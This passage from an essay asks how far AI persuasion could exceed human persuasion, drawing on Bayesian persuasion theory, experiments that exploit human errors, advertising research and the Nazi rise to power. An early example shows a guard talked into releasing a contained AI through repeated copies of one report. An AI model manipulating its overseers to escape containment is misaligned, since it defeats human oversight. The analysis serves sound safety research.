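Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains nothing from being free to conceal results if his target is a perfect Bayesian who knows which tests he ran, since she can treat his silence as bad news for his case. Courts don't rely on judges to be this suspicious. In the United States, for example, prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused.

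Counting the same evidence more than once can do even more harm. Suppose the guard reads a report that is ten times as likely to appear if the emergency is real. His belief should rise from 1% to about 9%. He then finds the same report on two other websites, which copied it from the first. If he treats the three as independent, his belief rises to 91%, and he releases the AI.

If such a report always appears in an emergency and appears 10% of the time otherwise, this trick works in about 11% of cases, ten times the bound. Weaker evidence repeated more times would work more often. A report that was only twice as likely to appear in a real emergency would be available in about half of all cases and would convince him after he had counted it ten times, though he might notice the copying long before the tenth report.

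Other departures from Bayes' rule make people harder to persuade. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers targets who move only part of the way towards the belief that the evidence supports. If the judge always moved halfway, the prosecutor's best single investigation would win a conviction 43% of the time instead of 60%. But she would also stay slightly suspicious after evidence that cleared the defendant, so a second investigation could raise the conviction rate to about 45%.

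The model also leaves out argument. A perfect reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, so only new evidence can move her. Real people often change their minds when someone points out an implication they had missed or a possibility they had never considered. An economist new to AI safety applies the model to persuasive AI in the post *Bayesian persuasion*. The model requires a defined set of possible world states, and a commenter doubted that anyone could define one in most cases.

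This makes the persuader's intelligence much more important. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) presents a theorem that no single assumption about how people update their beliefs gives the best strategy in every persuasion problem. A persuader must therefore find out how a particular target reasons, ideally during the attempt to persuade them. No amount of skill can move a perfect Bayesian beyond a firm limit. For everyone else, the limit depends on how large their mistakes are and how quickly a persuader can discover them, and nothing in the theory implies that this limit is close to what the best human persuaders achieve.

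### Epistemic vigilance

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that people cannot be as easy to fool as these examples suggest. They reasoned that communication can last only if listeners usually benefit from it, because listeners who were regularly misled would stop listening, and speakers would then gain nothing by talking. People must therefore have mental checks, which the researchers called epistemic vigilance, that test a speaker's reliability and a claim's plausibility before they accept the claim.

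Some of these checks assess whether the speaker is competent and whether they have a reason to deceive. Others compare the claim with what the listener already believes. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argued that these checks work well enough that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. In his view, people are more likely to reject a true message than to accept a false one, and propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they already think. He also argued that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them.

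Vigilance should be strongest when a lot is at stake and the speaker's interests obviously differ from the listener's. The guard in the example would probably examine the report closely before releasing the AI, and might notice that all three websites had the same source. People are much less careful about claims that seem harmless, so a mistake that is common in everyday life may be rare in important decisions.

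But each check has a weakness that a skilled persuader could exploit. Comparing a claim with existing beliefs gives little protection against someone who knows those beliefs and builds the argument on them. It also takes time and knowledge, and it gets harder as the number of claims grows. Making more claims is one of the things that make AI more persuasive in experiments. Checking the speaker's record doesn't help against a persuader who behaves well for months and then deceives the target once. Vigilance is therefore a good reason to doubt that people will believe any stranger with a clever story, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody could do better than the best human persuaders, whom it evolved to resist.

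### Experiments that search for exploitable errors

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) also looked for human weaknesses, using three simple games. They trained a neural network on records of people playing each game until it could predict their choices. Training a second program, the adversary, on real people would have taken too long, so they trained it to exploit this network and then tested it on new players.

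In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward, trying to make players prefer one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply reward only the target. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% we might expect from equal rewards.

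The adversary worked mainly by a kind of selective disclosure. It put the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw most of them. It also had to be trained for the kind of player it faced. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, instead of the model that imitated people, steered that model towards the favoured square only 58% of the time.

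People in the same game are also susceptible to patterns. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which 3,521 people each made 100 choices against one of several algorithms. One algorithm rewarded the favoured square in a regular pattern and stopped the pattern when a player tried the other square.

The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it had no access to players' responses. The 139 players who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random.

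The third game is the closest to ordinary manipulation. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to equalise final earnings, narrowed the earnings gap between the two sides, so the same method can also encourage cooperation.

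Tiny changes to a picture can make an image-recognition program mistake a bear for a truck, but people usually still see the bear. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used programs trained to resist such changes and found that the changes that still fooled these programs often fooled people too.

Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of nine kinds of animal. The changes were less than a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs. With the most effective program, participants no longer named the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Because the size of a change is totaled over the whole picture, a small change can still redraw an ear or a beak.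 Some participants may have been correctly reporting what the altered picture now looked like.

Less noticeable changes have much weaker effects. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two almost identical versions of a picture for as long as they wanted and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes moved their choices only about 3 to 7 percentage points away from an even split. By contrast, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines about images designed to fool machines fell nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answer options.

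These effects differ from control over important decisions in several ways. The participants had little to lose. Dezfouli and colleagues paid theirs 40 cents plus, in two of the games, a cent for each reward or unit of money they earned. Participants also had few options, and the experimenters controlled almost all the relevant information. Someone deciding whether to hand over their savings can wait, look again and ask a friend. If a persuader needed that person to make five errors, each with an independent 70% chance, all five would happen only 17% of the time, though a persuader who could try again after each failure would do better.

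The experiments show that a machine can find weaknesses by searching a model of people, without anyone telling it what the weaknesses are. They are not evidence of superpersuasion, because none of them used persuasive language or compared the machines with skilled human manipulators. Whether such a search could work for serious decisions depends largely on whether anyone can build an equally good model of how people make them.

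### Physical limits

People can take in words only so fast, however clever the message is. Adults typically read about 240 words a minute and speak about 150. A typical conversation in the experiment on British policy lasted 14 minutes. Someone who did nothing but read for that long would get through about 3,400 words. A language model can write faster than that, but the person wouldn't have time to read the extra words.

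The target must also be willing to listen. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) models a persuader who can convey only a limited amount at a time and a listener who finds listening an effort and can stop whenever she likes. In the original prosecutor example, the investigation makes the judge no more likely to reach the right verdict, so she would refuse to hear the evidence if it took any effort. If she would listen only in return for 10 more correct verdicts per 100 cases, the prosecutor would have to incriminate 20 innocent defendants instead of 30, and his success rate would fall from 60% to 50%. Busy or bored people are therefore partly protected, unless the persuader is useful or entertaining enough to make listening worthwhile.

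Human persuaders face the same limits on reading and attention, so these limits don't show that humans are already close to the best possible persuaders. The limits restrict how many words a person can take in, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sequences. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but people have tested only a tiny fraction of the rest.

A persuader can also observe very little of a target's brain activity. A text conversation reveals what someone types and how long they take. A camera and microphone would add facial expressions and tone of voice, but would not directly show the activity of individual brain cells. Research on monkeys gives some idea of what more precise control requires. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used slightly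 altered pictures to increase activity at chosen sites in the brains of three macaques.

The researchers implanted electrodes in monkeys' brains and recorded the responses to more than 10,000 pictures. Overnight, they fitted a computer model to about ten recording sites in a brain region that contains about 10 million neurons, and the next day they showed the monkeys new pictures altered using the model. The intended change in activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended change. But the model predicted that no single alteration would work on every picture, so they had to compute a new one for each picture. They did not test whether the monkeys behaved any differently.

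Nobody could use a chat window to learn what a stranger's individual neurons are doing, which counts strongly against the idea that some string of words could make a person do anything at all. Ordinary persuasion needs far less information. It can be enough to know that someone is lonely or afraid of losing their job, and people often reveal such things without being asked.

Predicting what someone will do months later is harder. In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If the error starts at e and doubles every d days, it reaches a size E, too large for the forecast to be useful, after T days:

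T = d × log₂(E / e)

If errors doubled every day, a thousandfold improvement in the initial measurements would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Nobody has measured a doubling time for human behaviour, and there may not be one. Many habits are easy to predict years ahead, but a chance meeting can change someone's plans in an afternoon.

This makes it very hard to write one message that will lead someone through a long series of unusual actions. But a persuader who stays in contact doesn't have to predict so far ahead. A chatbot that someone talks to every day can adjust to how yesterday's conversation went, so it has to predict only until the next one, although friends, family and events may change the person's mind in between.

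## How science and engineering differ from persuasion, and where their own limits lie

People can notice what a persuader is doing and stop responding, whereas steel doesn't become harder to weld when engineers learn how to weld it. This is one reason technological skill might keep growing after social skill has levelled off. It may also matter that engineers can often check their work easily, and that a discovery usually lasts longer than a change of opinion.

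### Audiences learn

A shopper who reads "only two left in stock" for the first time may hurry to buy. Once she has learned that shops use this line to rush people, it makes her suspicious of the shop. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) calls what she has learned "persuasion knowledge", which is an understanding of what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. People use it to revise their opinion of the seller as well as the product, so a tactic they recognise can leave the seller worse off than saying nothing.

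People can also build up resistance in advance. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire and his colleagues tested beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal. Some participants read weak arguments against the belief, along with replies to them. Others read only arguments in its favour. Those who had read the weak arguments and replies held on to the belief better when they later read a stronger attack. McGuire called this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. It gave some protection even against arguments that the earlier reading had not covered.

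Researchers now use short videos and games to inoculate people against misinformation. The protection tends to fade without reminders, and it may be largely general suspicion. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with such games and found that players had mostly become more willing to call any headline false, and were little better at telling true headlines from fake ones. General suspicion would hamper honest speakers as well as manipulators.

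A persuasion tactic can lose most of its effect when millions of people meet it for years, as happened with banner advertisements. One of the first, for the phone company AT&T, appeared on the website HotWired in October 1994. The founder of the agency behind it told the trade publication Digiday that 44% of the people who saw it clicked on it. Techdirt's *Error 402* quotes the ad's writer, who gives the same figure and adds that later banners get about four clicks from every 10,000 viewers, which is lower by a factor of 1,100. Andrew Chen, a technology investor, generalizes from such comparisons to a law that every marketing channel becomes less effective over time.

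The starting figure is unreliable, however. MediaPost's *Happy 20th Birthday, Banner Ads. Now, Please, Retire* (2014) gives 78% for the same ad, and in 1994 people had to count views by hand. The ad was also a novelty, and clicking on it led to a page of links to great museums. Many later banners offered things few viewers wanted, so people may have ignored them without having learned anything about persuasion.

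A lower click rate doesn't always mean less influence. If an advertiser's click rate falls to a thousandth of what it was, but the advertiser shows a thousand times as many ads, the number of clicks stays the same. Bruner (2005), in *The Decade in Online Advertising*, a report for the advertising company DoubleClick, describes people installing pop-up blockers and skipping television commercials. Yet spending on advertising in the United States stayed near 2.2% of GDP from 1994 to 2004, while advertisers moved money into new forms such as search ads, which reach people already looking for something. This is consistent with advertisers finding new tactics about as fast as audiences tired of old ones, although companies may also have kept paying for ads that no longer worked.

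Human psychology changes far more slowly than advertising. Flattery and false friendship have worked for thousands of years, even though almost everyone knows about them. Each new generation starts out unfamiliar with the old tricks, and people find tricks harder to recognise when they are lonely or in a hurry. Audiences also learn mainly from tactics that many people see and discuss, so a chatbot that used a different approach with each person would give the public much less to compare.

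Engineers sometimes face opponents that adapt, too. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and hackers study new security systems. People would also look for countermeasures to weapons and surveillance, which are among the technologies most likely to give a superintelligence power over them.

### Rivals answer

Persuaders often compete with someone arguing the other side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) ran experiments on political questions such as whether a city should let a hate group hold a rally. Arguments that stressed free speech and arguments that stressed public safety moved participants in opposite directions. People who read equally strong arguments on both sides ended up with roughly the same opinions as people who had read neither. A weak argument could backfire when participants read it alongside a strong one from the other side.

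This kind of cancelling can hide a lot of skill. Suppose two opposing campaigns could each shift average opinion by 8 points if the other stayed silent, and their effects subtract. Together they leave opinion where it was. If both become twice as persuasive, opinion still doesn't move, although either campaign could now shift it by 16 points alone. Someone who looked only at election results might conclude that persuasion had reached its limit.

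Scientific rivals rarely undo each other's work in this way. If two companies develop vaccines for the same disease, patients have two vaccines. Military technology is more like campaigning, since better armour can cancel the advantage of a better shell.

Competition protects people only if they hear both sides and the sides are fairly evenly matched. A private conversation with a chatbot includes no opposing speaker unless the person looks for one. In the example above, a persuader who could shift opinion by 30 points would still gain 22 against an opponent who could shift it by only 8. Rival AIs of similar ability arguing for different causes might largely cancel each other out, but a single superintelligence with no equal would not be offset in this way.

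### Checking what works

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and it can run a program to see whether it passes its tests. An AI can therefore attempt such problems thousands of times, and its developers can reward it automatically for each success. A persuader has no comparable way to check whether someone has really changed their mind.

Finding out whether advertising works can be expensive, even for companies with millions of customers. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large field experiments by American retailers and brokerages, which had spent a total of $2.8 million on digital ads. The median confidence interval for the return on that spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, enough to run from a 50% loss to a 50% profit. According to a World Bank blog post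 on an earlier version of the paper, only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to detect whether the ads had any effect.

The difficulty is that purchases vary hugely from person to person. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the mean, as happens when most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a proportional rise r in average sales, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly:

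n = 2 × (2.8 × c / r)²

Here c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With c = 10, detecting a 5% rise takes about 630,000 people in each group, and detecting a 1% rise takes nearly 16 million. Watching who buys cannot replace an experiment, because advertisers aim their ads at people who were likely to buy anyway.

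Some outcomes are slow to appear as well as noisy. To learn whether a conversation made someone loyal for five years, a persuader has to wait five years, however fast it can think.

AI developers may be able to avoid some of these costs. Practising on simulated people is cheap, but an AI that trains on a faulty simulation will learn to exploit the faults. Real users provide better evidence, since some tell a chatbot that it has convinced them. Stated opinions are also less noisy than purchases. If people's ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, about 10,000 people in each of two groups are enough to detect a one-point difference between the group averages. A chatbot that held a million conversations a day could reach both groups in half an hour.

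Training has already made models more persuasive, but an AI trained on people's opinion ratings will mainly learn to change those ratings. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. To train an AI to win lasting commitment, developers would need to measure that commitment, which is much harder to do quickly.

Much of science also has poor feedback. A drug trial can take years and many patients, and its result may still be unclear. Mathematics and programming have an advantage over both medicine and persuasion because their results are easier to check.

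### What lasts

An engineer can use calculus without reinventing it. Because researchers start from methods others developed, improvements can build up over decades. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, gives the example of genome sequencing. The Human Genome Project cost about $2.7 billion, while sequencing a genome to research standard now costs less than $500, a more than five-million-fold drop.

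Opinions need more upkeep. The effects of messages often fade, supporters lose interest, and a party that wins one election has to win the next. Suppose a movement recruits 1,000 people a month through advertising and loses 10% of its members each month. It will stop growing at 10,000 members, when its losses equal its gains. If it recruited twice as many people a month, it would stop growing at 20,000.

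The result is different if the members do the recruiting. Suppose that every 100 followers of a religion bring in 12 new ones each year, while 10 leave. Membership grows by 2% a year and doubles every 35 years. If they brought in 14 instead of 12, it would double about every 18 years. A small gain in persuasiveness can therefore make an enormous difference over a few centuries, though only until hardly anyone is left to recruit.

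Institutions can also preserve influence after enthusiasm fades. A law usually stays in force after the voters who demanded it turn to other concerns, and a church can use one generation's donations to build schools for the next. A persuader who got followers to recruit others, give money and help pass laws could accumulate power much as an inventor accumulates tools.

### Physical bounds

Some limits on technology are better established than any limit on what people can be talked into. An engine that takes in heat at temperature Th and releases waste heat at temperature Tc, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most this share of the heat into useful work:

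1 − Tc / Th

A gas-fired power station whose turbine runs at 1,600°C, in surroundings at 27°C, could be at most 84% efficient. The best stations already exceed 60%, so at those temperatures even a superintelligence could not get 50% more electricity from the same fuel.

Computers are much further from their limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must use at least this much energy:

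E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 700 watts to perform roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit calculations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each one. Even if every calculation had to erase 1,000 bits, the chip would use more than 200,000 times the minimum energy. Engineers will probably meet other obstacles before they reach this limit, such as transistors that become unreliable when packed too tightly. Landauer's limit itself applies only to erasing information, and physicists have described computers that would erase very little.

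Technology therefore has absolute limits, and the argument depends on how far away they are. Engineers can calculate that distance for an engine or a chip, but nobody can calculate it for persuasion except in idealised cases such as the prosecutor and the judge. Even a well-understood limit may apply to only one way of doing something. Candle makers could have reached the limit for candles without learning anything about the limit for electric lamps.

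### The rising cost of new ideas

Progress can become more expensive long before it reaches a physical limit. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, split the growth that comes from research into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The pace stayed steady for decades, but a doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Measured this way, research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years.

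In a 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues report similar declines elsewhere. For crop yields, research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Across the American economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. They also mention evidence that inventors now file their first patents later in life and work in larger teams, which suggests that people have to learn more before they can add anything new. AI might avoid this problem, since one copy can have everything that another has learned.

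These findings show diminishing returns but not a plateau, and whether returns diminish at all depends on the units. Over 40 years, a doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million. With 18 times as many researchers, each adds nearly 60,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher did at the start. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements and acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

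Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that firms now produce more patents for a given amount of research, and that the link between patents and growth in output per worker has stayed fairly steady. The decline is in the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because some cover major inventions and others trivial ones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways to measure research productivity, and these do not rise and fall together.

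Moore's law is also difficult to interpret. As *Below the Surface* points out, chipmakers face physical limits as well as rising costs, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

For a superintelligence, the important question is whether research effort can grow faster than research gets harder. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that it might. If AI systems become as capable as human researchers, more computing power will mean more researchers, and the gain could be far larger than the slowdown that Bloom and colleagues measured. The paper leaves open whether this will happen before AI research itself slows down.

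Adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, partly because they duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort over a year would make research only about 30 times faster. The figure for AI could be closer to 100. Some of the apparent waste among humans may arise because the most capable people become researchers first, so expanding a field lowers its average ability, but additional copies of an AI would be as capable as the original.

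### What intelligence cannot hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considered what might limit a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This would consist of millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, since hiring more pilots doesn't help much when there aren't enough planes.

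Many experiments take a fixed amount of time because cells grow and animals age at their own speed. Experiments often also have to run in sequence, because each depends on the results of the one before. Suppose researchers spend eight years of a ten-year project thinking and two waiting for cells to grow. A machine that thought 100 times as fast would finish in about 2.1 years, and an infinitely fast one would still need two.

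In other cases, a lack of data limits progress. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but need more results from accelerators to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same evidence. A superintelligence could also predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than is possible now. Laws and customs cause further delays, for example by requiring long clinical trials, and nobody can get around the laws of physics.

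Amodei expects intelligence to overcome some of these obstacles in time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster tests on cells. He thinks that ten times as many major biological discoveries a year might be possible, because some past ones could have come much earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one participant thinks he is still too cautious, and doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks.

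*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that, in physical work, adding AI researchers to the same laboratories would help less and less, because thinking and equipment complement each other.

Several of these obstacles apply to persuasion too. Amodei includes communicating with people among the things that can't go much faster, and people's lives are hard to predict far ahead. But a conversation can be over in 15 minutes, and a machine can hold many at once, whereas a single experiment on mice may take months. If only the speed of feedback mattered, we might expect AI to improve at brief conversations sooner than at drug development.

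### A mathematics score and a change of opinion

AI's recent progress in mathematics makes its progress in persuasion look small. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026), the best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. In the experiment on British policy, by contrast, AI beat human persuaders by less than ten points.

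The earlier mathematics score was on the original 50 problems, and the later one was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If errors had made it impossible to score on 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, leaving those out would have raised the earlier score from 5% to only about 9%.

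Either score is much harder to compare with an attitude change, because a mathematics score is the share of problems a system solves, while an attitude change is a percentage-point shift in an average rating. That shift can be small even when a persuader has won over everyone who disagreed.

How much a test score rises also depends on which problems the test contains. Suppose all the problems on a test are equally hard, and a given gain in ability always multiplies the odds of solving one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount. Going from 5% to 97.6% multiplies the odds by about 770. On a much harder test, where the weaker system scored 0.001%, the same gain in ability would raise the score to only 0.8%. Someone who saw only the harder test might think AI had barely improved at mathematics.

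A score near 100% means that few problems on the test are left for the system to solve, not that mathematics has a ceiling. The problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so the result fits the argument that AI learns fastest where feedback is easy to get. It provides much less evidence about sciences that depend on slow experiments.

A fairer comparison would follow the same series of models in both fields and measure each model against the best humans at the same task. In mathematics, models and humans would attempt new research problems. In persuasion, they would argue for the same positions, with the same time limit, to randomly assigned people. If newer models kept pulling ahead in mathematics while their average lead over the best human persuaders stopped growing, and their audiences still had plenty of room to change their minds, that would be evidence that persuasive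 ability levels off before mathematical ability does.

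## Demagogues, founders of religions and conquerors

Experiments can't test what a persuader could do with ten years and a whole country, so people who argue about superpersuasion often turn to history. In one online exchange, the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that an AI could do better than the best cult leaders of the past. Nostalgebraist thought an AI might match L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but was sceptical that it could be a "super-Hubbard" who wins over people with no inclination to join cults.

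Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Hubbard looks like the limit only because people stop calling someone a cult leader once the following is large enough. He placed Adolf Hitler above Hubbard, and Muhammad above Hitler. He did not accuse Muhammad of manipulation but considered him a genius at creating movements. He thought we should worry about the level above Muhammad.

This ladder ranks leaders by how much they achieved, not how persuasive they were. A leader may also owe success to an economic crisis, an army or a rival's mistake. The ladder is evidence of a high limit on persuasion only to the extent that persuasion produced these achievements.

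Alexander credited Hitler's rise entirely to social skill, and some of his evidence is sound. The party that became the Nazi Party had a few dozen members when Hitler joined in 1919. Anton Drexler, one of its founders, reportedly said after hearing Hitler speak that he had a big mouth and the party could use him. Alexander got other details wrong. Hitler's father was a customs official, not a worker, and Hitler became head of the government more than thirteen years after joining the party, not ten.

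Alexander also wrote that historians put Hitler's approval at 90% while he was fighting a war on two fronts. But Nazi Germany had no reliable opinion polls. In *The 'Hitler Myth'* (1987), the historian Ian Kershaw reconstructed public opinion from secret reports by the regime and its opponents. He found that Hitler's popularity peaked around the defeat of France in 1940 and fell steeply once Germany was losing. Much of the admiration came from his victories, so it is poor evidence of how persuasive he was.

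Alexander's better argument is that many countries have had racism and discontent, but there has been only one Hitler. That suggests Hitler had something other agitators lacked, but his own record suggests it wasn't enough on its own. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler was already a practised speaker in 1928, although Prussia, the largest German state, still banned him from speaking in public. The greatest change between the two elections was the Depression, which put millions of Germans out of work.

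### Hitler's speeches

Worry about Nazi propaganda helped start the scientific study of election campaigns. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar, surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election and found that the campaign mostly activated their existing leanings. But American campaigns are often evenly matched, so their effects may cancel out. Hitler campaigned far more than any of his rivals, which should make his influence easier to detect.

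Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether Hitler's speeches won votes in the places where he gave them. They traced 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting people again each time they came.

Hitler chose where to go and favoured populous areas, where the Nazis tended to do worse, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would be misleading. The researchers therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from facts such as its number of voters, its distance from an airfield and whether Joseph Goebbels, the party's other leading speaker, had appeared there. They paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had about the same chance, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in the two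 between elections. A county counted as visited if its main town was within 10 km of a speech. They left out unvisited counties close to the visited ones, because the speeches might have affected voters there too.

Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits were within one percentage point of zero, measured as a share of eligible voters. The Nazi vote doubled between 1930 and July 1932, but the estimated effect of a visit in that period was negative. Counties he visited several times did not differ clearly from those he visited once, and large rallies did no better than small ones.

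The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg limited the campaign to six days and didn't campaign himself. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances, as many as five in a day. Selb and Munzert found that the appearances won him some votes, but far too few to beat Hindenburg. This fits the idea that persuasion works best when nobody answers it, though one election can't establish that.

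Before the 1930 election, Hitler's visits seem to have reduced turnout by 2.4 percentage points. The Communists lost votes and the Nazis gained none. Nazi campaigning often involved violence, so a likely explanation is that some Communist voters were too frightened to vote. If so, intimidation could have raised the Nazis' share of the votes cast without changing anyone's mind.

The results don't rule out a large effect on the people who heard Hitler speak. Suppose 10,000 people in a city of 200,000 voters attend a rally, and half of them already support him. If he convinces 20% of the other 5,000, he gains 1,000 votes. That would be remarkable for a single speech, but it is only 0.5% of the city's voters, which the study could easily have missed. Effects should have been easier to see in small counties, where one rally could reach a larger share of voters, but Selb and Munzert looked for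 a difference there and found none.

The same arithmetic limits how much of the Nazis' rise Hitler's speeches could explain. Even if the 4.5 million attendances had all been by different people who opposed the Nazis, convincing 20% of them would have gained the party 900,000 votes. Between May 1928 and July 1932 the Nazis gained about 13 million. The speeches could account for most of that gain only if the people who heard them convinced many others.

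In a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, the researchers concluded that Hitler's charisma as a speaker mattered less than the conditions around him. This is plausible, but their study measured only the votes that his visits added nearby, not the other ways a charismatic speaker might help a party.

### German radio before and after Hitler took power

Radio gives a better test of mass persuasion, because it reached people in their homes and its political message suddenly reversed. Until 1929 German stations mostly avoided politics. The government then kept the Nazis off the air and introduced political news that favoured its own side. On 30 January 1933, five weeks before an election, Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the stations.

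*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) estimated radio signal strength in each district from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. It then compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with stronger and weaker signals, adjusting for differences such as population, occupations and earlier voting.

In September 1930, when radio favoured the government, the Nazis gained less where reception was better. They won 18.2% of the vote, compared with an estimated 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, after the stations changed hands, the Nazis gained more where reception was better. They won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. The signal had no clear effect on voting in 1928, before the news turned political. The reversal in 1933 also appeared with signal strength held fixed at its level in any one year,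 so the cause was probably what the stations broadcast rather than changes in where people could hear them.

Adena and colleagues calculated persuasion rates of 36.8% for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazis' message in 1933. The Nazis' rate may be lower partly because they had only five weeks, and because many of the poor workers they were trying to win over didn't own a radio. The government also had an easier task, because it only had to put people off extremist parties, and a listener who stayed at home on election day counted as a success. Both rates depend on the assumption that each radio subscription reached four voters.

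Nazi radio accounts for about a quarter of the party's gain between the November 1932 and March 1933 elections. During the March campaign, the government arrested Communist leaders, closed opposing newspapers and suspended most civil liberties, while Nazis attacked their opponents' meetings. After the election, the Nazis persuaded two other parties to help pass a law that let Hitler's government rule without parliament. By that summer, they had outlawed every other party.

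The Nazis gained control of the radio through Hitler's appointment as chancellor, not through an election victory. Their vote had fallen from 37.3% in July 1932 to 33.1% in November. Hindenburg had earlier refused to appoint Hitler, but he accepted a plan by the former chancellor Franz von Papen, who believed that he and his allies could keep Hitler under control. The crucial persuasion at that point took place among a handful of politicians, and Papen did much of it.

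Once the dictatorship was in place, the effect of radio depended on what listeners already thought. Adena and colleagues studied towns that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century. In towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, better radio reception in the 1930s was associated with more deportations of Jews, many of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. In towns with no such attacks, it was associated with fewer deportations. The broadcasts seem to have worked best on people who already leaned towards antisemitism and to have put off some others, much as Hugo Mercier's account of epistemic vigilance would predict.

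### Father Coughlin and Roosevelt

Charles Coughlin, an American Catholic priest, had a radio programme that drew about 30 million listeners a week in the 1930s. Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 was accusing him of serving bankers and communists. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) compared otherwise similar counties with better and worse reception of Coughlin's broadcasts, and found that better reception reduced Roosevelt's vote in 1936.

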